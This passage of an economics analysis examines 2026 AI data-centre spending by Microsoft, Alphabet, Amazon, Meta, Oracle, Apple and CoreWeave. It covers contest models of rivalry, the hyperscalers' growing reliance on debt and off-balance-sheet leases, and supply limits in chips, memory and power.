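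The AI market may also have several winners. If firms divide the market in proportion to their compute and care only about their average gain, the result is the same as before. If a fixed number of firms win equal shares instead, total spending falls, because extra compute is worth less to a firm that already has a good chance of winning something. Suppose five firms compete, and each winner after the first is drawn from the remaining firms by the same rule. They spend $675 billion in total if two firms each win half of the prize, and $522 billion if three each win a third. Whether firms divide the market by compute or compete for a fixed number of equal shares, a general rise in the price of compute leaves total spending unchanged.

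A more serious problem is that the model fixes the size of the prize. More compute should make the market larger, by making models better and letting companies serve more customers. Suppose that firms share the industry's revenue in proportion to their compute, and that one percent more compute raises that revenue by a third of a percent, as it does output in Wachter and Wachter's formula. A 10 percent rise in the cost of compute then reduces the quantity of compute by 13 percent and spending on it by about 5 percent, the same as in the formula without rivalry.

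Rivalry instead raises the level of spending. With these numbers, five competing firms would buy about four times as much compute as a single firm that owned the whole market, because each ignores the revenue it takes from the others. The fixed prize makes spending completely insensitive to cost. Spending should therefore respond very little to costs if AI companies are mostly fighting over existing business, and more if they are creating new business.

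In the contest model, if a firm's four rivals together spend an extra $10 billion, the firm does best to cut its own spending by almost $4 billion, because each unit of compute now adds less to its chance of winning. Only a firm that owned more than half of all the compute would respond by buying more. The model can explain high total spending, but if firms are raising their budgets because their rivals have, there must be another reason. They may, for example, treat a rival's spending as evidence that the prize is larger than they thought.

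### Whether a race produces too much investment

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competing firms can together spend too much on research. Society needs to make a discovery only once, but each competitor pays for its own attempt. In a patent race, a firm that finishes a day before its rival wins the entire prize, even though the public gets the discovery only a day earlier. The reward for speed can therefore be much greater than its social value. In their analysis, the industry can spend too much even when each firm does too little research, because the firms duplicate one another's work.

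Zhang and colleagues use their data on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, to compare two opposing effects on investment. When a leading model loses revenue share there, newer models from other companies take about four fifths of it. Much of what a new model earns therefore comes at its rivals' expense, which economists call business stealing. A company that counts this revenue as a gain will invest more than is good for society. However, customers often gain more from a better product than they pay for it, which pushes investment the other way.

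But Zhang and colleagues estimate that the harm to rivals from business stealing is only three quarters of the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. They conclude that the race produces too little investment, because companies ignore both effects and the benefit is larger. The result depends on the logit model, a standard model of demand in which the comparison depends only on market shares. It also assumes that companies set prices without regard to the future and don't change their strategies in response to one another. Relaxing these assumptions might reverse the conclusion. The estimate covers only the development of models, so it can't show whether companies are building too many data centres.

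These arguments are about whether spending is too high or too low, not its elasticity. They matter for judging a policy that reduces spending. Society loses less from a cut than the firms do if much of the compute only helps firms overtake one another, and more if customers get large benefits that firms can't charge for.

### Apple and the firms that stay out

Apple is a counterexample to the idea that rivalry forces large technology companies to spend. Its capex fell from $12.7 billion to $9 billion in the year to September 2026, less than 2 percent of its revenue, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $600 billion over four quarters. Apple could have afforded to join them, since its free cash flow was roughly twice theirs combined, according to Prior's *Apple's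 (NASDAQ: AAPL) $9 Billion Capex Bet* (2026). Asked whether Apple would change course, its chief executive, John Ternus, said that "we're spending what we need to spend".

Apple does invest in AI in other ways. Its research spending, part of which went to chips and AI models, rose by 32 percent to $45.8 billion. It also relies on partners for some of its AI services. Prior expects the cloud computing behind the new Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to appear among the costs of its services business. Apple's capex therefore understates its use of compute, as Anthropic's does. Still, Apple has chosen to build far less than the others.

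This is consistent with a race if Apple has less to win. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can rent AI compute to their existing cloud customers, whereas Apple mainly sells devices and has no comparable cloud business. In the five-firm contest, a firm stays out if the prize is worth at least a quarter less to it than to the other four. The other four then spend $750 billion in total, only $50 billion less than all five did. A fairly modest difference in expected returns can therefore explain why one firm spends $9 billion and another spends $200 billion.

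Very few firms have joined the race. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than six of more than 500 large US companies account for the surge in technology capex. They also had a language model use annual reports to score how deeply each company had adopted AI, and found no significant correlation between adoption and capex. Most companies evidently think they can use AI without owning the computers. Apple scored lower than the other six of the largest US technology companies, so its restraint in spending may partly reflect slow adoption. Its shares still rose by about 25 percent in 2026 up to early November, while those of the four big spenders ranged from a loss of 11 percent to a gain of 6 percent.

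The firms that did join have kept raising their budgets under pressure from investors, who worry about falling behind and about overspending. On the July 2026 call at which Alphabet raised its forecast, analysts asked Pichai whether Google had lost the lead to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta nearly doubled its capex over the year to the third quarter, even as the spending squeezed its profit and free cash flow. Both companies' revenues were growing quickly at the time, so a firm with no rivals to fear could have made the same decisions because it expected the equipment to be profitable.

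## The view that outside finance is becoming the limit

Until recently, the hyperscalers seem to have paid for most of their AI data centres out of profits. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls estimated that the industry had spent $500–600 billion since 2023 and found that a significant portion came from the firms' own earnings. A firm that spends its own money doesn't have to persuade a lender that a data centre will pay off.

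Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, argues that this protection is ending. In his July 2026 Econbrowser post, *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, he points out that investment now exceeds cash flow, so the firms have to sell bonds. A new project must then earn at least the yield that bond buyers demand, and some firms must pay a premium on top. Business investment kept rising while the Fed raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023. Chinn thinks AI spending may be less immune from now on, but he doesn't estimate how much less.

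### Why a firm's own cash is cheaper

Chinn's argument relies on what economists call the pecking order, in which firms spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell new shares only as a last resort. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave the standard explanation in 1984. Managers know more about their firm than investors do, so when a firm offers new shares, investors suspect that the shares are overpriced and pay less for them. Lenders worry less because they receive a fixed amount unless the firm defaults, and a firm that spends its own cash avoids the problem.

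In the user-cost theory, the source of the money makes no difference. A firm with spare cash could buy government bonds or its own shares instead of servers, so a rise in market interest rates also raises the cost of using its own cash. Chinn can be right only if managers overlook this or outside money costs more than the firm's own.

Suppose a firm requires a 10 percent return on projects it pays for with its own cash and 12 percent on projects it has to borrow for. If its cash runs out when the best remaining project would earn 11 percent, it stops investing. A small change in interest rates then has no effect on its spending, but an extra dollar of cash raises spending by a dollar. If its prospects improve and many more projects would earn over 12 percent, the firm starts to borrow, and its spending begins to respond to what lenders charge.

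Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen tested this idea in 1988, using data on 422 US manufacturing firms from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that a firm paying almost no dividends probably needs all its cash for investment, while a firm paying large dividends could invest more by cutting them. An extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents of extra investment among the firms that paid the least, compared with 23 cents among those that paid the most. The comparison held constant each firm's stock-market value relative to its assets, a measure meant to capture expected profits.

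Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disputed the interpretation in 1997. They read the annual reports of the 49 firms with the lowest dividends and concluded that these firms could have raised the money to invest more in 85 percent of the years. They also found that investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms that seemed least short of money. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied that Kaplan and Zingales had misjudged which firms were constrained.

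A second objection is that high cash flow often predicts high future profits, which stock-market value measures imperfectly. When Timothy Erickson and Toni Whited corrected for that measurement error in 2000, the effect of cash flow on investment disappeared. The best evidence on the other side is Owen Lamont's 1997 study of oil companies, which cut investment even in their non-oil businesses after the oil price collapsed in 1986, though the prospects of those businesses had not obviously changed. Cash can therefore affect investment in itself, but a correlation between the two doesn't prove that a firm is financially constrained.

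The hyperscalers present the same difficulty, because demand for AI raises both their cash flow and the profits they expect. Their recent behaviour is easier to interpret. Their spending has outgrown their cash flow, which would have been impossible if they could not raise outside money.

### How much outside money the firms need

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft still had a large surplus. The table draws on two Chinese-language reports of the companies' results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) and *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026). The Oracle figure is for the three months to August and comes from *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

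| Firm | Free cash flow in one quarter, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 |
| Meta | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 |
| Oracle | −5.4 |

A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to customers. Late deliveries held down Microsoft's spending, so its surplus might otherwise have been smaller. Oracle's cash flow included $11.4 billion in advance payments from customers, without which the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion. But Amazon's position has clearly changed, with its free cash flow going from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

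*AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P expects all five firms, and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's latest quarterly results suggest that this forecast may be too pessimistic, at least for Microsoft.

Bonds have covered much of the gap so far. The five hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). For 2026, Wall Street forecasts collected by De Vere and colleagues centre on $300 billion of bonds from AI-related companies with good credit ratings, a wider group than the five hyperscalers.

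Investors have started to charge more for the risk that hyperscalers default. BIS found that the price of insurance against default rose, especially for the firms with lower credit ratings. It attributes the rise both to the volume of new debt and to doubts about whether the projects will pay off.

This evidence fits Chinn's claim that firms now depend on lenders, but it doesn't show that lenders are holding back spending. Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend more in 2027 even though both are already short of cash, and Alphabet kept its plan after its share price fell steeply following the October results.

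### Borrowing through separate companies

Much of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the hyperscalers' new computing capacity will cost about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will provide more than half. Debt would make up about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion. Most of that debt, around $800 billion, would come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

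Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which will cost about $30 billion, shows how this works. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 the joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site under five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of each lease, but the joint venture would then sell the part Meta gave up. Meta would have to pay the difference if the sale raised less than a guaranteed price, so lenders get most of the security of a twenty-year lease.

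The joint venture's bonds pay 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow the money itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will pay through its rent, will total more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Meta evidently accepted this expense because neither the debt nor the future rent counts as a liability in its accounts for now. That protects its credit rating and, he argues, the high valuation that investors give software companies.

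The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

Outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power supply, which make up about a third of the cost of a new AI data centre. Loans typically cover 70 to 80 percent of that part. The hyperscalers largely buy the chips with their own money, so a higher interest rate on the loans has a limited effect on the whole project. If loans cover 80 percent of the building and power supply, one extra percentage point of interest adds only 0.27 points to the yearly cost of the complete data centre. Under Wachter and Wachter's formula, with the 15 percent depreciation rate that includes buildings, this lowers the desired stock by 1.3 percent. A refusal to lend would reduce investment far more, because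 the chips are useless without a building.

### Why capital gets more expensive as firms raise more

Investors will probably require a higher return as they supply more money, although the user-cost calculations so far assumed that the required return stays the same however much they supply. An insurer that already owns many data-centre bonds would lose money on all of them at once if demand for AI fell, so it will want a higher yield before buying more. Data centres also offer less diversification than they once did. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in listed data-centre landlords used to move about half as much as the overall stock market and now move about as much.

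Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. In 2026, S&P staff asked investors about AI infrastructure and heard concerns about overbuilding, hidden obligations and who would bear the losses if a tenant left. Alvarez expects investors to keep lending but become more selective (*Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious*, 2026).

Economists call this an upward-sloping supply curve of capital. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra $100 billion the five hyperscalers borrow raises their required return by half a percentage point. The next table shows their purchases with and without this effect, again assuming that a one-point rise in the required return reduces the equipment they want by $79 billion.

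| Change in 2027 purchases, $ billion | Investors supply any amount at the same return | Required return rises as firms borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow falls by $100 billion | 0 | −28 |
| Better prospects make firms want $100 billion more equipment at the old return | +100 | +72 |
| Market interest rates rise by one percentage point | −79 | −57 |

When lenders charge a firm a higher premium the more it borrows, its spending depends on its cash flow and responds less to expected profits. Its spending also responds less to market interest rates, because if the firm borrows less when rates rise, it pays a smaller premium, which offsets part of the increase. So Chinn's conclusion that firms are more sensitive to interest rates when they borrow holds only if those firms paid little attention to rates when spending their own cash.

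Wachter and Wachter study how uncertainty affects required returns across the economy. They assume a 4 percent chance each year of another jump in AI productivity as large as the first. People who expect to be richer save less, which raises the risk-free rate, the return on an investment that cannot default. The equity premium, the extra return investors require from shares, also rises because shares would pay off most after a jump, when people are already richer and need the money less.

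In their main result, which assumes an economy that consists entirely of AI and moderate risk aversion, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. The effect is much weaker while AI is a small part of the economy. The last column of the table applies both increases to AI equipment, starting from a required return of 15 percent.

| AI's share of output | Risk-free rate | Equity premium | Change in desired AI equipment |
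|---|---|---|---|
| No AI jumps | 3.63% | 0.39% | – |
| 8% (moderate scenario) | 3.81% | 0.42% | −0.8% |
| 19% (transformative) | 4.00% | 0.55% | −2.0% |
| 39% (singularity) | 4.18% | 1.00% | −4.2% |
| 100% | 4.16% | 3.53% | −12.3% |

AI equipment is riskier than the average investment, so its required return could rise by more than these figures imply. Wachter and Wachter also think their method understates the full effect. But a 12 percent fall is small compared with the 2.7-fold increase in equipment that they infer from spending, so a general rise in required returns is unlikely to stop the boom. If finance does become the limit, it will probably be because investors refuse to give particular firms more money.

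### Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle is the large firm closest to being limited by outside finance. It has signed $664 billion of contracts that it has not yet billed for, almost as much as Microsoft's $677 billion. But Microsoft has more than four times Oracle's quarterly revenue and can pay for its data centres out of its own cash flow, while Oracle has to raise much of the money first.

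In the year to May 2026, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex and had free cash flow of −$23.7 billion, down from −$0.4 billion the year before. In June it said it would raise $40 billion from lenders and shareholders over the following year, including an already announced $20 billion share sale. Its shares fell by as much as 10 percent in after-hours trading, according to *甲骨文資本開支超預期 擬倍增集資 市後股價瀉一成* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, which many bond investors avoid.

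On 28 October Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through May 2030, half from shares and half from debt. Refinancing old debt doesn't count towards the cap. *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, calling the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". Oracle said its capex would peak in the fiscal years ending in May 2027 and May 2028 and then decline. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the first half of 2028 and to reach at least $30 billion in the year to May 2029, a year in which analysts had expected it to be negative. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that the shares rose by as much as 14 percent that day.

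Oracle used the whole allowance within a week. On 2 November it priced $10 billion of new shares at $116 each, 11 percent below the previous closing price and 20 percent below the price on the day of the announcement. The 11 percent discount meant it had to issue about 13 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Its new bonds carried interest rates of 7 to 8.65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). This is roughly what the pecking-order theory predicts for a firm that can no longer rely on its own cash.

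The cap did not reduce Oracle's fundraising for the current year, because only $20 billion remained of the $40 billion it had announced in June. It has not reduced current spending either. Oracle's capex guidance for the year to May 2027 was $70 billion in June and $90–95 billion in October, though the two figures may not cover the same items. Oracle still plans to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next couple of years, which would bring its total to more than ten.

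Oracle can do this because some suppliers will let it pay later, and some customers will pay in advance or bring their own chips. The cap applies to new debt and shares. At the end of August, Oracle had also committed to $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These arrangements let it supply more computing power without raising more money itself, but they make it more dependent on a few large customers.

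The promise to spend less after 2028 is harder to interpret, because investors may have forced it on Oracle, or Oracle may expect to have finished the data centres its customers ordered. The clearest sign of a financing limit would be Oracle turning down profitable contracts because it could not pay for the equipment. In a statement on 20 November, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for its contract with OpenAI and expected to fund its own growth starting in the fiscal year that ends in May 2029.

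CoreWeave is even more exposed because it has no large, older business to pay for new chips. It has expanded by borrowing against its chips and customer contracts, including $7.5 billion from lenders led by Blackstone in 2024. Companies finance aircraft in a similar way, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that chips are riskier collateral because they lose their value sooner. On 3 November, the day after Oracle set the terms of its share and bond sale, CoreWeave's shares rose by 7 percent, Oracle's by 6 percent and Microsoft's by 2 percent, according to *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026). One day of trading is weak evidence, but we would expect this order if investors saw CoreWeave as the most dependent of the three on outside money.

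If lenders required higher returns, Oracle and CoreWeave could therefore cut their spending a lot, and Microsoft very little. The effect on the industry would be smaller than on Oracle, because Microsoft or another firm with spare cash could serve some of the customers Oracle could not.

### Projects already under way

Most existing projects have some protection if lenders become more cautious. More than half of the hyperscalers' bonds in 2025 had maturities of more than five years, and the Hyperion bonds run until 2049. Private lenders usually charge a floating rate, but De Vere and colleagues expect borrowers to exchange it for a fixed one through interest-rate swaps. Once a firm has borrowed at a fixed rate and started building, higher interest rates don't raise the cost of finishing. Many projects also have a tenant on a long lease.

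Interest on new debt is still small compared with what firms are spending. An interest rate one percentage point higher on the $300 billion of bonds expected in 2026 would cost an extra $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend that year.

This reply works for a year or two, but it doesn't cover projects that firms have yet to finance. On Morgan Stanley's estimate, outside investors must provide roughly $1.5 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and they can change their terms on any money they have not yet committed. Existing data centres will also need new money, because a building with a twenty-year loan will need several generations of chips before its owner has repaid it.

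Signed contracts also depend on the customers being able to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they could not finance large data centres on their own and so rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle could lose the income it needs to repay its debt, even though the interest rate on that debt is fixed.

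## The view that chips, memory and power set the quantity

In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that it would spend about $190 billion that year and would still be short of computing capacity until at least the end of 2026. It had the money and the customers but could not get enough chips, memory and finished data centres. If every large buyer faces the same shortage, cheaper borrowing or a better profit forecast mostly makes them bid more for the same equipment. Prices and suppliers' profits rise first, and the amount of compute rises later, once suppliers have built more factories and power plants.

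### How a subsidy divides between price and quantity

A subsidy is the simplest way to show this. Let ηS be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which suppliers increase the quantity they deliver when the price rises by one percent. Let ηD be the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price they pay falls by one percent. Suppose the government pays s percent of the cost of every purchase, and sellers respond by raising their price by p percent. Buyers then pay about s − p percent less than before.

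The extra quantity, q, must be the same for both sides of the market:

sellers deliver q = ηS × p

buyers want q = ηD × (s − p)

Setting the two equal gives the rise in the seller's price:

p = s × ηD/(ηS + ηD)

Multiplying this by ηS gives the rise in quantity:

q = s × ηS × ηD/(ηS + ηD)

This example assumes a 10 percent subsidy and a demand elasticity of 1.5, the value in Wachter and Wachter's formula. In a year when factories are already full, with an assumed supply elasticity of 0.3, the subsidy raises the quantity by 2.5 percent and the seller's price by 8.3 percent. Buyers pay only 1.7 percent less than before, and sellers keep about 83 cents of each dollar of subsidy. If the supply elasticity rises to 3 once new factories have opened, the same subsidy raises the quantity by 10 percent and the seller's price by 3.3 percent.

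| Supply elasticity | Rise in seller's price | Rise in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 15.0% |

The last row also describes a subsidy for a single buyer too small to affect the market price. That buyer would purchase 15 percent more even in a year when the whole industry could get only 2.5 percent more.

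The same reasoning applies to interest rates and expected returns. On the earlier figures for 2027, a 1 percent lower price would make the five large hyperscalers want about $33 billion more equipment. That is 3 percent of their purchases that year, so the demand elasticity for yearly purchases is about 3. The next table shows what happens to those purchases if all five firms want to adjust within the year.

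| Change in 2027 | Quantity if prices stay fixed | Supply elasticity 0.3 | Supply elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return rises by one percentage point | −7.2% | quantity −0.7%, price −2.2% | quantity −3.6%, price −1.2% |
| Productivity rises by 10 percent | +20% | quantity +1.8%, price +6.1% | quantity +10%, price +3.4% |

When supply is tight, the quantity of compute depends little on how strongly buyers respond to costs. Doubling the demand elasticity from 1.5 to 3 raises the effect of the 10 percent subsidy on quantity only from 2.5 to 2.7 percent. Powell could therefore be right that interest rates have little effect on the amount of AI compute, even if managers watch them closely.

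### Evidence from tax credits and machinery booms

In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, Goolsbee (1998) tested whether suppliers raise prices when the government subsidises investment. He used the US investment tax credit, which let firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. Congress introduced the credit in 1962, suspended it in the late 1960s, restored it in 1971, made it more generous in the mid-1970s and abolished it in 1986. The rate also differed between types of equipment, so he could compare changes in the credit for each type with changes in its price.

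He found that a 10 percent credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, and that the effect lasted several years. Wages also rose for the workers who made the equipment. He estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1, which gives a price rise of 6 percent in the formula above. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs or little import competition.

Later studies challenged this result. Whelan (1999), in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment*, pointed out that the credit became more generous just as oil and raw materials became much more expensive. Equipment makers may have raised prices because their own costs had risen. Without accounting for those costs, Whelan found that a 10 percent credit was associated with a 3 percent price rise, close to the 3.9 percent in one of Goolsbee's estimates. Once he included them, the relationship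 disappeared for most types of equipment and turned negative on average.

House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2019), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data, but the price effect shrank when they used revised figures and more years. They found that a subsidy worth 1 percent of the price raised equipment purchases by about 2 percent and US equipment production by about 1 percent, with imports supplying the rest. Imported equipment grew from less than 5 percent of US equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015.

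Edgerton (2011), in *Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms*, studied price booms instead of tax changes. In the 2000s, rising prices for houses, crops and oil increased demand for the machines that builders, farmers and drillers use. These booms had little to do with the cost of making machines, so they show how suppliers respond to demand.

| Machinery | Rise in quantity | Rise in price |
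|---|---|---|
| Construction | 44% | 5% |
| Farm | 40% | 8% |
| Mining and oilfield | 75% | about 15% |

These changes are relative to earlier trends. Edgerton's combined estimate of the supply elasticity is about 5. House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, used a tax break from the early 2000s to estimate it at 10 to 20.

The later studies are more convincing about ordinary machinery, but AI equipment is closer to the cases where Goolsbee found the largest effects. The booms Edgerton studied lasted four to seven years and began just after a recession, when machinery makers had room to increase output. AI suppliers already have long backlogs, and hyperscaler capex is roughly doubling in a year. Imports also help less, because buyers everywhere rely on the same few chip and memory makers. American buyers can still outbid foreign ones, so supply is more elastic when a federal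 tax incentive raises American demand than when demand rises worldwide.

### Chips and packaging

Larger compute expansions take longer. Epoch AI estimates the following lead times between planning an expansion and being able to use it.

| What the expansion requires | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
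| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, partly because ASML, the Dutch company that makes much of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The industry's supply elasticity is therefore low over six months, higher after two years and higher still after five.

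An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and stacks of fast memory so close together that data can move between them quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this work. A shortage of packaging can limit the supply of finished chips even when there are enough processors. Packaging lines are easier to add than chip factories, though, and in 2025 TSMC said it was working to double its packaging capacity within the year.

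Suppliers must also believe that demand will last. A factory that opens in 2030 earns nothing from a boom that ends in 2028. According to Epoch AI, chip manufacturers were among those who reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024. Long contracts move some of the risk to the buyer, so they encourage suppliers to expand much more than a one-year subsidy would. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments may be having this effect.

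### Memory

Memory provides the clearest evidence of rising prices. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that memory prices have risen substantially and that AI demand is also making consumer electronics more expensive. Microsoft expected expensive memory to shrink the PC market and so reduce its Windows revenue.

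AI companies can get more memory without any new factories by outbidding the makers of PCs and phones. Suppose the world produces 300 units of memory, of which AI companies buy 100. Suppose also that a 10 percent price rise leads producers to make 1 percent more (3 units) and other buyers to cut their purchases by 5 percent (10 units). AI companies can then buy 13 more units, an increase of 13 percent. The supply elasticity they face is therefore 1.3, although the elasticity of total production is only 0.1.

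This becomes harder as AI takes a larger share. If AI companies already buy 200 of the 300 units, the same price rise brings 3 units from producers and only 5 from other buyers. AI companies get 4 percent more, and the supply elasticity they face falls to 0.4. An elasticity estimated from the early years of the boom could therefore be too high for later years.

### Power and construction workers

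Electricity prices show little sign of a shortage. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) said they had risen about 5 percent over the previous year, when consumer prices as a whole rose 3.8 percent. Cook mentioned much larger pressure on the prices of chips and other high-tech equipment.

But the price of electricity is a poor measure of how hard it is to connect a new data centre. Utilities mostly make new customers wait for a connection instead of selling places to the highest bidder. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical US power plant completed in 2023 was finished almost five years after its developer applied to join the grid. A firm that wants power sooner can build its own supply, as xAI did when it brought in gas turbines for its Colossus data centre in Memphis. This adds to the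 project's cost, but doesn't appear in the price of electricity.

Construction also needs electricians and other skilled workers, who take years to train. Cook reported that wages in the specialist construction trades had "picked up notably". Part of the extra money firms spend on data centres therefore goes to higher wages for existing workers. Epoch AI's lead times don't include the time needed to train more workers, so they may be too short.

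A data centre needs chips, memory and power at once, so relieving one shortage may only expose another. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his problem was now a lack of buildings with power to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. By April 2026 Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, was emphasising the installation of processors and storage more. When power is the limit, a subsidy for chips alone does little to increase the amount of compute in use.

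### Microsoft's falling forecasts

Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capex from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, but neither cut shows that the company wanted less compute.

The first was an accounting change. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft began spreading the cost of its buildings over a longer period, so more of its future data-centre leases would count as operating leases. Microsoft's capex figure excludes operating leases.

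The second came from late deliveries by outside suppliers. Some of their contracts for GPU computing slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, so a delay of a few weeks can move billions of dollars from one year to the next. Hood expected capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrived.

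Demand seemed to be strengthening at the time. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent in the quarter to September, up from 40 percent in the quarter to March. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said. She had an obvious reason to blame suppliers for the lower spending, but the growth in revenue supports her claim.

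Microsoft may have partly caused the delay. IREN, one of the smaller cloud companies that supply it, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to early 2027. IREN blamed suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it didn't name. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked IREN for better networking equipment. The press also reported in November that Microsoft was considering dropping some of the smaller cloud companies. If it does, later cuts could reflect a real change in what it wants to rent, though it might replace the rented capacity with its own.

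### Has supply already proved elastic?

The obvious objection is that the industry roughly tripled the world's stock of compute in 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80 percent in the year to June 2026 and to nearly double its data-centre network within two years. Some estimated lead times have also proved too long. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal.

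Prices in 2025 also support the objection. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the stock of AI computing power in the United States tripled in both 2024 and 2025. The amount added in 2025 would then have been three times the amount added in 2024. Hyperscaler capex rose by only 69 percent in 2025, so the average cost of new computing power would have fallen by more than 40 percent if all capex is counted. If $150 billion a year was ordinary spending and is excluded, the AI part of capex tripled and the average cost stayed about the same.

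This shows that supply can grow fast, but not how strongly it responds to demand. Much of the growth came from better chip designs and from factories that suppliers had already decided to build, and would have happened even if demand had risen less. To estimate the supply elasticity, we would need to know how much extra compute suppliers delivered because buyers offered to pay more.

Microsoft's experience suggests that supply has been growing without catching up with demand. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, had expected the shortage to ease in the year to June 2026, but she abandoned that forecast by October 2025, and a year later demand still exceeded supply. The objection is strongest over three to five years, when today's high prices can pay for new factories. Over one year, a sudden rise in demand must still mostly raise prices.

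### How much of the rise in capex is higher prices

Microsoft's April forecast can be split roughly into price and quantity, because about $25 billion of the $190 billion was for higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the total was 61 percent higher than the year before, which implies capex of about $118 billion in calendar 2025.

| Microsoft's capex, $ billion | |
|---|---|
| Calendar 2025 | 118 |
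| Additional equipment and buildings, before the price increase | 47 |
| Higher component prices | 25 |
| Forecast for 2026, made in April | 190 |

Higher prices account for about 35 percent of the increase in Microsoft's planned spending, and additional equipment and buildings for the other 65 percent. This means Microsoft planned to buy 40 percent more, at prices 15 percent higher on average. The split is uncertain because Microsoft didn't say which earlier prices it used for comparison.

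The price increase was steeper for the components themselves. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If that share also applied to the April forecast and the whole $25 billion came from higher prices for such equipment, those prices rose by about a fifth.

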